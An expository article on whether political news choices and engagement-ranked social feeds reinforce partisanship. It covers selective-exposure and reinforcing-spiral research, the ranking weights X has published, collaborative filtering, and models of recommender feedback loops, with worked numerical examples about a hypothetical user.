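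The two findings are compatible. The experiment always offered four sources side by side, all equally easy to choose. On the web, most visits went to a few large sites that both sides used, and people who sought out partisan sites tended to read a lot of other news as well. A strong preference among equally easy options may therefore have little effect on what people usually read. However, the browsing figures describe the audiences of whole sites, so they would not show whether a conservative visited a mixed site and read only its conservative columnists.

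A survey from the 2004 election, which Garrett also describes, shows that people can seek agreeable information without avoiding opposing information. Americans who got news online had encountered more information in favour of their own candidate than those who did not, and no less in favour of the opponent.

### Why most spirals level off

Even a mild preference for agreeable information could have large effects if it reinforced itself. The communication scholar Michael Slater proposed in 2007 that media use changes people's attitudes, which then affect the media they use next. Thomas, Shehata and colleagues (2021) set out the predictions of this reinforcing spirals model in *How to Capture Reciprocal Communication Dynamics*. Attitudes and media use can strengthen each other, but Slater expected this only for limited periods, when an event or a prominent issue sets it off. Most of the time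 he expected stability, because people choose agreeable material only as far as they need to feel secure in views that matter to them.

In some people, the mutual reinforcement continues but only maintains an already strong attitude. Someone who already reads mostly partisan news can't read much more of it, and attitudes have the ceiling Trilling described. Slater thought spirals would "rarely lead to extremes of attitude or behavior". He expected stronger spirals in people who identify closely with a closed group, since they hear little from outside it that would moderate their views.

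Partisanship and partisan reading can reinforce each other in a spiral that still fades, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a televised debate leaves Dana one point more partisan than usual on some scale, and 80% of any such change would normally survive to the next month. For each extra point, she also reads three more partisan articles a month, and each article adds 0.02 points. Her extra reading restores 0.06 of each point, so 86% survives. The change now takes about four and a half months to halve instead of about three, but it still fades. It would grow only if her reading restored more than 0.2 of each point, which would take more than ten extra articles a month per point. She might read that much for a few weeks before an election.

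There is some evidence that chosen news strengthens existing views. In a COVID-19 experiment reported in *News Framing and Preference-Based Reinforcement*, participants chose between commentaries from two Austrian broadcasters, ORF and Servus TV. Their choice predicted how serious they thought the pandemic was afterwards, even after controlling for their earlier opinion. It was a much weaker predictor than that opinion, with standardised coefficients of 0.15 and 0.83 respectively. Because participants chose for themselves, unmeasured differences between them could explain part of the effect.

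Detecting a whole spiral requires a panel study, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly. Such studies are easy to misread, because people who read more partisan news may be more partisan at every interview without either one changing the other. Evidence of a spiral would be that when people read more partisan news than they usually do, they later become more partisan than they usually are, and that when they become more partisan than usual, they later read more partisan news than usual.

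Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which the adolescents who most often used several media at once had more attention problems. But when an adolescent's multitasking increased, this did not lead to more attention problems later, nor did more attention problems lead to more multitasking. When they applied six common statistical models to the same panel data, the results differed, and their simulations showed that some models could lead researchers to the wrong conclusion.

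Panel evidence suggests that people's political views and their choice of agreeable news reinforce each other only weakly. Dahlgren, Shehata and Strömbäck (2019), in *Reinforcing spirals at work?*, surveyed the same Swedes three times between 2014 and 2016. People tended to choose print and online news that matched their position on the left–right scale, and this strengthened their position over time. But they were not very selective overall, and they also read a good deal of online news from the other side, which limited the effect.

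Studies that measure only economic left and right may underestimate how selective people are. *Selective Exposure and New Political Cleavages*, which used four Swedish surveys from 2020 and 2021, found that people's cultural values explained their news choices better than their economic views did. Few earlier studies had followed selective exposure over time, as Valera-Ordaz and colleagues (2025) noted when they examined whether it grows stronger in Spain.

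Media choices and attitudes can reinforce each other in a spiral, and other people can change how it develops. In *Dynamic Spirals put to Test*, Song and Boomgaarden simulated people who chose partisan media and talked politics with each other. How far their media choices and attitudes reinforced each other depended on their discussion networks together with the election context. A panel study that records only what people read would miss the influence of those they talk to.

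Kalra's trial of random delivery in India partly tests Slater's thermostat comparison inside a social feed. Some users went looking for the hateful posts they had lost, as the comparison would predict, but they did not replace all that they had lost.

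## What an engagement-ranked feed learns from behaviour

When Dana spends four minutes reading a conservative column and silently disagreeing with it, X records only the time she spent. The ranker uses records like this from Dana and every other user.

### From a few thousand posts to 35

X's feed is the best documented because X publishes its ranking code. In August 2026 it added the weights it gives to different kinds of engagement, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X (2026) described the main stages in notes to its May release, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the August code, adds many of the numbers.

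When Dana opens the app, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts she follows, and others come from a search of the whole platform. X drops duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked, and posts containing words she has muted.

The search has to compare Dana with a huge number of posts quickly, so X represents her and each post as a vector, which is a list of numbers. One neural network produces Dana's vector from her profile and recent engagement, and another produces the posts' vectors. X scores a match by multiplying the numbers in corresponding positions and adding the results. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and Dana's was (0.8, 0.1). A post at (0.9, 0.2) would score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and a post at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, so X would retrieve the first. Real vectors are much longer,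 and even the small demonstration model that X released uses 256 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until people's vectors match those of the posts they engaged with, without anyone deciding what each number stands for.

A larger model, adapted from the chatbot Grok, then estimates how likely Dana is to take each of several dozen actions on each candidate. She might like it, reply, repost it, follow its author, mark it "not interested" or report it. X multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds the results:

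score = Σ weight × predicted probability.

Peter Mick reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model, and his *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists most of the weights as of early December 2026. The table uses his figures for everything except the ordinary reply, which had a weight of 5 in August. That weight probably still holds, because X adds 15 to it when the post comes from someone who follows the user back, and the total of 20 has not changed.

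| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Click | 0.274 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follower | 20 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

X multiplies these weights by the predicted chance that one particular user will act, not by the number of likes or reports a post has received. Some users were therefore wrong to conclude, after dividing the weight for a report by the weight for a like, that one report cancels hundreds of likes. Reports are rare, so the predicted chance of one is usually tiny and would hardly affect the score without a large weight. A 0.01% chance that Dana will report a post lowers its score by 0.023, about as much as a 3.3% chance of a like would raise it.

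Suppose X is ranking two posts for Dana. One is a holiday picture from an old classmate she follows, who doesn't follow her back. The other is a stranger's joke about her political party. The probabilities are invented.

| | Classmate's picture | Stranger's joke |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 8% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Weighted sum | 0.142 + 0.050 − 0.028 = 0.164 | 0.007 + 0.400 − 0.111 = 0.296 |
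| After the discount for strangers | 0.164 | 0.222 |

Dana is twenty times as likely to like the picture, but the joke ranks higher because she might reply to it. The discount in the last row comes from a rule in the August code that cuts scores by a quarter for posts from accounts the user does not follow. Dana can object to such posts by marking them "not interested". If that raised the predicted chance of her doing so again from 0.2% to 0.4%, the joke's score would fall to 0.138 and the picture would rank higher.

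X makes several more adjustments after the sum. The model scores each post separately, so one prolific author could fill the feed. To prevent this, X cuts an author's second post to 62.5% of its score and the third to about 44%, with later ones falling towards 25%. It also passes over posts that closely resemble those already chosen, accepting somewhat lower scores in exchange for variety. X moves one post by a smaller account up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to see how people respond. It then selects 50 posts, removes any that fail its checks for problems such as spam and violence, and shows 35.

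X raised the penalty for "not interested" four times between August and early December, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* had already noted that platforms change such weights often. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the live feed runs on exactly the published code. Mick found new labels that would cancel the points for predicted replies on posts that fish for them, but the public version lacked the switch to activate the labels. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought an earlier release without the weights was of little use for understanding how the platform works.

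### Neighbours who have never met

A ranker could infer little from Dana's own history about her interest in subjects she has never encountered. Recommenders therefore also use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will engage with from what other users with similar records engaged with.

Suppose Dana has engaged with a baseball clip, a comedian's joke and two posts by a conservative activist. Carl, a retired mechanic three states away, engaged with the clip, both of the activist's posts and a fishing video. Ruth, who works with Dana and votes the same way, engaged with the joke and two recipes. A common measure of similarity divides the number of posts two people both engaged with by the square root of the product of their totals. This is 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75 for Dana and Carl, and 1/√(4 × 3), or about 0.29, for Dana and Ruth, so the feed shows Dana the fishing video before the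 recipes.

This amounts to homophily inferred by a machine, though it lacks most of what sociologists meant by the word. Lazarsfeld and Merton studied friends who shared a social characteristic or an opinion. Dana and Carl have never been in contact, and they differ in age, occupation and politics. Both habitually respond to the same activist, whom Carl cheers on and Dana argues with.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) compares collaborative filtering with social filtering, which recommends what a user's contacts engaged with. The arithmetic is nearly the same, and the main difference is that people choose their own contacts, whereas collaborative filtering uses their behaviour to select their neighbours.

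X's system uses vectors instead of lists of neighbours, with a similar effect. If Dana and Carl engage with the same posts, both their vectors have to match those posts, so training tends to move the vectors closer together. The ranker can still partly distinguish the two users, because it predicts likes and replies separately and Carl probably likes the activist's posts as well as replying to them. However, X's published list of predicted actions has only one entry for replies, so Carl's "well said" and Dana's "this is false" count as the same action.

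The inferred groups will often overlap with the ones sociologists study, since people of the same age or town tend to enjoy some of the same things. A recommender can then reproduce a social division that nobody gave it as data. It can also group people across such divisions, as when it treats Carl as a better guide to Dana than Ruth is.

### Training on what earlier rankings showed

Suppose the ranker shows Dana 40 posts by activists and 4 by newspapers in one week. She opens 4 of the activists' posts and 2 of the newspapers'. Judged by number of clicks, she prefers activists two to one, but she opens half of the newspaper posts she is shown and only a tenth of the activist posts.

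X's model estimates how likely a user is to act on a given post, which should prevent the crudest version of this mistake. But four newspaper posts are a small sample, and an earlier version of the ranker had picked those four because it predicted high engagement. The records don't show how she would have responded to the posts it left out.

People's preferences affect what a system recommends to them and what they choose from the recommendations, so their choices reflect both what they wanted and what earlier rankings showed them. A system that trains on those choices as if they were pure preference partly learns from its own past decisions. Chaney and colleagues call this problem algorithmic confounding.

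The simulated communities each had 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user chose one item per round, and ten new items appeared every round. The users already knew, on average, 98% of what an item was worth to them, so they had little need for recommendations. But they also favoured items near the top of the list, as real people do. A user would choose the item in tenth place over the one in first only if it was worth more than six times as much to them.

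The researchers tested four ways of recommending items: by overall popularity, by matching item attributes to users, by what a user's contacts chose, and by matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that learns vectors for users and items. They compared these with a random order and an ideal order based on each user's true tastes. They paired each user with the one the system considered most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen.

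Algorithms trained only once made the paired users slightly more alike than ideal recommendations would have, but similarity then returned to the ideal level. When retrained in every round, all four methods made users more alike than ideal recommendations did, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in what users got out of their choices. The users who gained least were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbour's. Even users paired at random became more alike, most of all when the system recommended by popularity.

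In the simulation, recommendations based on users' contacts made random pairs of users about as similar as matrix factorisation did. The simulation could hardly have shown a big difference, because the researchers built the social network by linking users with similar tastes. Real friends often share a neighbourhood or an employer but disagree about what is worth watching.

No user's tastes changed in these runs, so the effect was not preference shift. It also differs from narrowing, because two people can each see a wide variety of posts and still see the same ones. In a preliminary test, the researchers weighted some observations more heavily to correct for what earlier recommendations had shown users. This made users less alike and better off. The slot X reserves for smaller accounts may help similarly by producing some evidence about posts the ranker would otherwise have buried.

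### Wanting a post and reacting to it

The simulated users never engaged with anything they disliked. Milli and colleagues designed their audit of Twitter to find out how far real users differ from that. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one controls for whom people follow, but it does not show what they want. Someone might follow a newspaper for its angriest columnist and have no way of asking for that columnist alone, so a ranker that promoted the angry columns would give that reader what they wanted. The researchers therefore also asked users which tweets they wanted to see.

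Users preferred the chronological feed's political tweets by 0.18 standard deviations, but across all tweets they rated the ranked feed's slightly higher, by 0.06. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one in politics. In Twitter's own randomised tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, and a company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that they preferred its political tweets too.

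The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and participants judged every tweet, though they would normally have scrolled past many. People may also claim better taste in surveys than they have, which is why economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than survey answers.

Some evidence suggests that people do care about their considered preferences. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to follow the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more. But they thought those based on their ideal preferences were a better use of their time, and were more willing to pay for the service that provided them and to use it again.

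In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement. Each user in the model has two sets of preferences. Impulsive preferences determine whether the user looks at the next post, and considered preferences determine whether they use the platform at all, taking into account the time they will waste on impulse.

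A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difficulty. On a typical evening, Dana's feed has ten worthwhile posts, each giving her 3 units of benefit. Viewing any post takes time that would be worth 1 unit to her elsewhere. She wants to stop after the tenth post, but after that post and each one that follows, there is a probability p that she views another on impulse. These extra posts give her no benefit, and on average she views p/(1 − p) of them.

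| Feed | Worthwhile posts | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 50% | 11 | 19 |
| More worthwhile | 15 | 50% | 16 | 29 |
| More tempting | 10 | 90% | 19 | 11 |
| More tempting still | 10 | 95% | 29 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 10 | 96% | 0 | 0 |

Both the more worthwhile feed and the more tempting one raise engagement above the original. Dana views 19 posts on the tempting feed and 16 on the worthwhile one, so a platform that tested them against each other would choose the tempting one, though it gives her less than half the benefit. Making the feed still more tempting keeps raising engagement until p reaches 96%. Opening the app would then leave her 4 units worse off than staying away, so she deletes it. In the full model, too, people have long sessions that do them little good, and engagement climbs until they abruptly quit.

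The platform in this model already has good intentions, but it needs information that engagement does not contain. The model includes nothing specifically political, and it explains angry feeds only to the extent that people find angry posts hard to resist.

### Replies to the other side

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the ranked feed with people's general values. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X completed a questionnaire on 19 values, such as caring, tradition and security. A browser extension collected their ranked feeds and the posts available from accounts they followed. The researchers used a language model to label the values each post expressed, then estimated how strongly the ranker promoted or demoted posts expressing each value.

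They then measured how closely each user's own ordering of the values correlated with other orderings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the exact reverse. The correlation with the values in posts from accounts the user followed was 0.302, as homophily would predict, and did not differ between the parties. The correlation with the values that the ranker promoted from among those same accounts' posts was −0.150.

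| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranker promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values the ranker promoted, repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

These correlations are weak, far from a reversal of people's values, and for Republicans there is hardly any relation. The ranker promoted posts about obeying rules, security and tradition more than posts about caring and being dependable. The promotion figures appear to be averages over all users. If so, the gap between the parties does not show that the ranker treated Democrats differently, because promoting tradition and security equally to everyone would suit Republicans better. Such a uniform push would be the kind of slant that Morosini and colleagues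 found with automated accounts.

Epstein and colleagues suggest a different explanation, based on replies. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that didn't fit theirs. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Democrats who argued with posts they disagreed with could therefore have been shown more of them, and argued with those too.

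The evidence for this is thin. The researchers had value labels for only 961 acts of engagement, by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies split between two parties. The researchers also didn't change anyone's feed, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test. Stanford's own summary, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, overstates the findings when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, matched people's values.

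Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave better support for the mechanism in a post responding to the study, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor" and that X had known angry replies brought people more of it. He said X fixed the problem in July 2026 by increasing the reward for predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. He described the increase as fifteenfold, but in the August code it is fourfold, from 5 to 20, and he gave no data for the reduction in ragebait.

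A ranker can show Dana more posts she opposes without any information about her politics, as long as it has a record of her replying to such posts and gives replies enough weight. Homophily alone would not predict such a feed. In the example of the two posts, the stranger's joke ranks above the classmate's picture whenever the weight on replies is above about 3.8. The same formula would give a like-minded feed to someone who replies mainly to people they agree with.

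X gave extra weight to replies between people who follow each other, and such people tend to be alike. If Dana's classmate followed her back, the holiday picture would score 0.314 and move above the joke. Dana would see less mockery from strangers and more posts from friends, who mostly vote as she does. X could instead have stopped relying on replies, for instance by ranking posts by the values users say they hold, as *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) proposes.

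## When repeated ranking and clicking narrow what a user sees

X ranks posts again each time Dana opens the app, based partly on what she did with earlier posts. A slight lean in her clicks can therefore build up over many rounds, even if her taste never changes.

### A narrower feed with the same taste

Suppose Dana's feed starts as half comedy and half news. She always clicks 55% of the comedy posts she sees and 45% of the news posts. After each round, a simple ranker divides the next feed between the two topics in proportion to their clicks in that round.

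She clicks on an average of 27.5 comedy posts and 22.5 news posts out of the first 100, so comedy gets 55% of the second feed. Comedy then has both more posts and a higher click rate, so its share of the clicks rises again. Each round multiplies the odds of comedy to news by 55/45, or about 1.22. If the ranker uses clicks per post shown instead, the click rates are 55% and 45% every round, and comedy's share stays at 55%.

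| Rounds | Comedy's share, following total clicks | Comedy's share, following clicks per post shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 55% |
| 10 | 88% | 55% |
| 20 | 98% | 55% |

When the feed follows total clicks, about 90% of Dana's clicks go to comedy by the tenth round. Her feed has narrowed without any change in her preferences, though someone who saw only those clicks might think she had lost interest in news. A researcher could check by giving her an even feed again and seeing whether she still clicked 55% of the comedy and 45% of the news.

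Dividing clicks by the number of posts shown is the simplest way to correct for past exposure, and Chaney and colleagues weighted their simulated observations for the same purpose. But once news is down to 12 posts in 100, chance will typically shift its measured click rate by about 14 percentage points, and if news disappears, there is no click rate to calculate. Recommenders therefore also need exploration, which means showing some posts they would not currently rank highly, to learn how people respond.

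Even a perfect estimate of click rates does not guarantee a varied feed. A ranker that knew Dana's click rates exactly and sorted posts by them would place every comedy post above every news post. If there were enough comedy to fill the feed, she would see no news. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, make the general point that ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility.

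The platform gains little from this narrowing. Dana clicks on 50 of every 100 posts in an even feed and 55 of every 100 in an all-comedy feed.

### When clicking strengthens the interest

The arithmetic changes if Dana comes to like comedy more because she keeps seeing it. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a user whose interests respond in this way. They write μ for the user's interest in an item, which can be a single post or a whole category. A positive μ means that the user likes the item, and a negative one means dislike. In their simulation, the user clicks an item with probability

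1 / (1 + e^−μ),

which is 50% when μ is 0, 55% when it is 0.2 and 90% when it is 2.2. A click then raises μ by a small amount δ, and passing over the item lowers it by δ.

A user whose interest starts slightly above zero clicks more often than not, which tends to raise her interest and make her click still more often. If her interest starts slightly below zero, it tends to drift towards dislike.

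Jiang and colleagues proved conditions under which a user's interest in an item must become extreme. If interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold, and some chance of falling when it is below it, then, given a further technical condition, it will eventually move arbitrarily far from its starting point, though it may come back. They call this weak degeneracy. Under strong degeneracy, interest goes to plus or minus infinity and never returns. This happens if, in addition, the size of each step is limited and the average step at high or low levels of interest pushes it further out by at least some fixed amount. Both results assume that the recommender never stops showing the item.

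In a simpler version of the model, each showing changes interest from μ to (1 + k)μ + b, where k is a growth rate and b is a constant push. Interest diverges when 1 + k is greater than 1 and settles at −b/k when 1 + k is between −1 and 1. Dana's partisan spiral after the televised debate faded because 1 + k was 0.86.

In this model, users' interests become extreme because of their own psychology, and the recommender only affects how fast this happens. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time for 5,000 rounds. Interests became extreme fastest when the recommender always chose the items for which interest reinforced itself most strongly, and next fastest when it knew the user's current interests exactly. Two recommenders that had to explore were slower. Random choice was slowest, but it still made interests more extreme. Exploration can also speed up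 the process, because it helps a recommender find the items that people get hooked on.

The proposed remedy is a steady supply of new items, so that nobody sees any one item forever. Social feeds already get new posts every minute, but this helps only if people are interested in particular posts rather than in topics. If Dana is interested in politics, a new political post feeds the same interest as the last one.

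Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that this model treats items as unrelated, when collaborative filtering works because a reaction to one item helps predict the reaction to another. Their model uses matrix factorisation. The system keeps a fixed vector x for each item and a vector u for the user, which it updates. The dot product of u and x is a score s, and the system predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s). It shows items with probabilities proportional to e^(βs), so a larger β favours high-scoring items more strongly.

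The user's true probability of liking the item is slightly different:

σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²).

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the user changes. The scaling factor α keeps the result between 0 and 1, and equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones. The drift function r(s) has the same sign as the score. It is largest for moderate scores and shrinks for extreme ones, since people with firm views have little room to change.

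So the user always likes a positively scored item a little more than the system predicts, and a negatively scored one a little less. The system corrects its error by making the score more extreme, but by then the user's preferences have shifted again. Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, as long as the item vectors vary in every dimension, u stays the same only at 0, where the system has no information about what the user likes. From any other start, u grows longer at every step. If γ is 0, however, the predictions are already right and u doesn't change.

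The user's taste keeps growing at every step, but most of the change comes early. Take a single item with x = 1, a user with γ = 0.5, a starting score of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1. The predicted chance that she likes the item rises from 52% to 78% after ten average updates, then to about 90% after a hundred and 93% after a thousand.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed drift. Kalimeris and colleagues assumed that a user's taste always moves beyond the system's estimate, in the same direction. They took starting preferences from real ratings of films and songs, but did not measure whether the raters' tastes drifted this way.

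### Opinions with an anchor

A person's existing beliefs can stop the runaway. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled one reader of a news site whose opinion on some issue lies between −1 and 1. Each article takes one side, so its position p is either −1 or +1. After seeing an article, the reader's opinion o becomes

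a · o₀ + b · o + c · p.

The weight a applies to her original opinion o₀, b to her current opinion, and c to the article, and the three add up to 1. She clicks with probability ½ + ½ · o · p, so she is more likely to click on an article on her own side. Headlines influence her even when she doesn't click.

The site keeps track of clicks per article shown for each side. With probability 1 − ε it shows the side with the better record, and with probability ε it shows the other. Once it has settled on the positive side, her average opinion approaches

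(a · o₀ + c(1 − 2ε)) / (a + c).

The table applies the formula to a reader who starts at 0.30, using weights of 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15 from one of the paper's simulations.

| Chance of showing the other side (ε) | Average final opinion | Articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 77% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 64% |
| 50% (no personalisation) | 0.15 | 50% |

With ε at 5%, the reader's feed is almost entirely one-sided, but her opinion stops at 0.60 because her original belief pulls it back. The site corrects for past exposure by counting clicks per article, but her feed still narrows because the site gives the winning side nearly every place.

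A few chance clicks at the start can also make the site settle on the negative side, and the same reader then ends up at about −0.30, on the opposite side from where she began. This can happen only when the original opinion is weak compared with the influence of the articles. Here, a reader who started above 0.9 or below −0.9 would stay on her original side.

In this model, the site gets more clicks by changing the reader's opinion. A more extreme opinion makes her clicks easier to predict, so the narrow feed gets 77 clicks per 100 articles, compared with 50 for the balanced one. For Dana, whose taste for comedy was fixed, the gain was only five. Whether recommenders have an incentive to change people therefore depends on how much their opinions and tastes can change.

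De Pasquale and colleagues use an even simpler model, in which users have no original opinion to return to. A user who starts slightly above the middle of the scale sees only content from the top and ends there, while one who starts slightly below ends at the bottom. The lack of an original opinion largely explains why these users end up differently from Rossi and colleagues' reader.

Two papers from 2026 extend these models to many users who influence each other. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, asked what happens when a platform tries to maximise engagement while also penalising its side effects. In their model, E is the reward for engagement. The platform pays penalties for polarised opinions (P), for moving opinions away from where they would otherwise settle (D), for strong recommendations (X) and for recommendations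 far from a user's current view (M). If these weights are the same for all users and topics, the problem is well behaved when

D + P + M > (E + 2M)² / (4(X + M)).

For example, if D and P add up to 1 and X is also 1, the reward for engagement has to stay below 2, whatever the value of M. Above that limit, maximizing the platform's goal may not produce a sensible policy. Mariano and Frasca constructed five examples of failure. In one, the best policy by the platform's own measure lets some opinions grow without limit. In another, every policy can be improved on, so there is no best one. They chose the weights to show that such failures are possible, and nobody has estimated the weights for a real platform.

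In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) simulated 600 users and 50 content creators. A recommender that matched users with the creators closest to their opinions produced tight clusters around creators. Their alternative uses people's social ties by targeting the average opinion of everyone within a few steps of the user in the network. Averaging over three steps broke up most of the clustering and kept users fairly satisfied, but averaging over six steps satisfied them much less.

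Some of this follows from the definitions, because Schüepp and colleagues measure satisfaction by how close a post is to the user's opinion, so a recommender that aims for any other opinion will lower satisfaction. The design also relies on friendships between people who disagree. In a network as segregated as the worst cases in the toy model of homophily, everyone within three steps of Dana would be on her side, and a recommender that aims for their average opinion would only show her more posts from that side.

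### One person's variety and everyone's

If a recommender introduces every listener to the same three new bands, each listener's collection becomes more varied, but those bands take a larger share of all listening. Researchers call this mix of more individual variety and less collective variety the diversity paradox. Earlier studies differ on how common it is, and some found that individual variety fell as well.

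Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tested it with simulations based on purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Simulated users made each choice either from a recommender's list of 20 items or on their own. The researchers varied the share of choices that came from the list, which they call the adoption rate, from 0 to 100%. They tried eight recommenders, retrained each one periodically and simulated two years of use.

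The study measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly everything. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had more even listening. The effect on individual Amazon customers was small. But across all Amazon customers, purchases became more concentrated as adoption rose. With one recommender, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. For example, when adoption of that recommender rose from 20% to 80%, coffee purchases rose 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell 86%. Collective concentration on Last.fm changed much less.

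When Barlacchi and colleagues followed users over time at a fixed adoption rate, individual variety fell steadily in both datasets and with every recommender. They conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. The apparent gain for individuals, which looks like the paradox at least on Amazon, is in their view an illusion created by comparing only the final results.

The second half of that conclusion goes too far. Variety fell at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the cause there. A likelier cause is how the simulated users choose for themselves, since 40% of the items they consider are their own past favourites and another 40% are popular with everyone. The measure may also rise simply because a shopping history gets longer. A customer's first ten purchases may all be different, but after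 two years she will have bought coffee many times.

The comparison between adoption rates is more informative about recommenders because everything else in the simulation stays the same. It suggests that individual and collective variety can change in opposite directions, and that the result depends on the catalogue and the algorithm. On Amazon, three of the recommenders more than doubled the average overlap between customers' purchases. On Last.fm, where people choose from a much larger range of artists, the largest increase was about 15%.

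### Why feeds rarely reach the extremes

As Trilling pointed out, many years of ranked feeds have not generally turned casual users into obsessives. If the runaway models described real people, feeds would do so within days. Suppose that a user of the kind Jiang and colleagues simulated starts with a 55% chance of clicking posts on some topic, and that δ is 0.01, the largest value they used. Ignoring chance, her click rate would reach 90% after about 520 posts on that topic. X shows 35 posts at a time, so fifteen visits could be enough.

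Jiang and colleagues cite a study that found milder narrowing on the film site MovieLens, where both the films recommended to users and the films they chose became less varied over time. Models in which narrowing levels off before reaching the extreme fit this finding better, and several ordinary features of life can make it level off.

One is satiation. Suppose Dana tires of comedy as it fills her feed, so that her click rate for it falls by one percentage point for every two points its share rises above 50%. When comedy reaches 70% of the feed, she clicks 45% of it, the same as for news. Neither topic then gains share, so the feed stays at 70% comedy even though the ranker still follows total clicks.

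Satiation also appears in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. They drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half of the items a click lowered the user's interest. Interest in such an item drifts back towards zero whenever it moves away from it. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item goes to an extreme and stays there, but the condition for this fails when δ is negative. These items meet only the condition for weak degeneracy, under which extremes can be so rare that none would occur in a user's lifetime.

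Limited time also limits this process. Once comedy makes up 98% of Dana's feed, the ranker can add only two more percentage points. If her interest grows, she can scroll for longer, but only until she has to sleep or go to work.

Other sources of information can do more to moderate a reader's views. Suppose Rossi and colleagues' reader gets only a quarter of her articles from the personalised site and the rest from elsewhere, evenly split between the two sides. With ε at 5%, she settles at about 0.26, slightly milder than the 0.30 she started with. The site is as one-sided as before, but it no longer makes her more extreme. Few people have such balanced surroundings, however, and homophily weakens the moderating effect of other sources independently of the ranker. If the other articles lean her way by 0.3 on average, as those from Dana's friends might, she settles at about 0.38.

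Platforms can also design feeds to limit this narrowing, most crudely by adding random recommendations. In De Pasquale and colleagues' simplest model, replacing one recommendation in five with a random one lowers the average opinion of a user near the top of the scale from 1 to only about 0.9. They prefer a rule that reserves a minimum amount of visibility for each viewpoint, with places near the top of the feed counting for more. The ranker can then select a post from the other side that the user might enjoy for another reason, such as its humour.

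Such a rule reduces clicks only slightly when a user's preferences are mild. If X had to keep at least 20% news in Dana's feed, she would click 53 posts in every 100, compared with 55 in a feed of pure comedy. But the rule has to apply to the right categories. X already lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, but a user could still see the same argument from ten different activists.

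Kalimeris and colleagues tested a related rule on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected users for whom more than 25% of the videos in an average week contained borderline nudity. For about 37,000 of them, they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the treated users saw fewer of these videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment shows that giving people less of what they had been watching need not reduce engagement, but it did not test whether their tastes had drifted beforehand.

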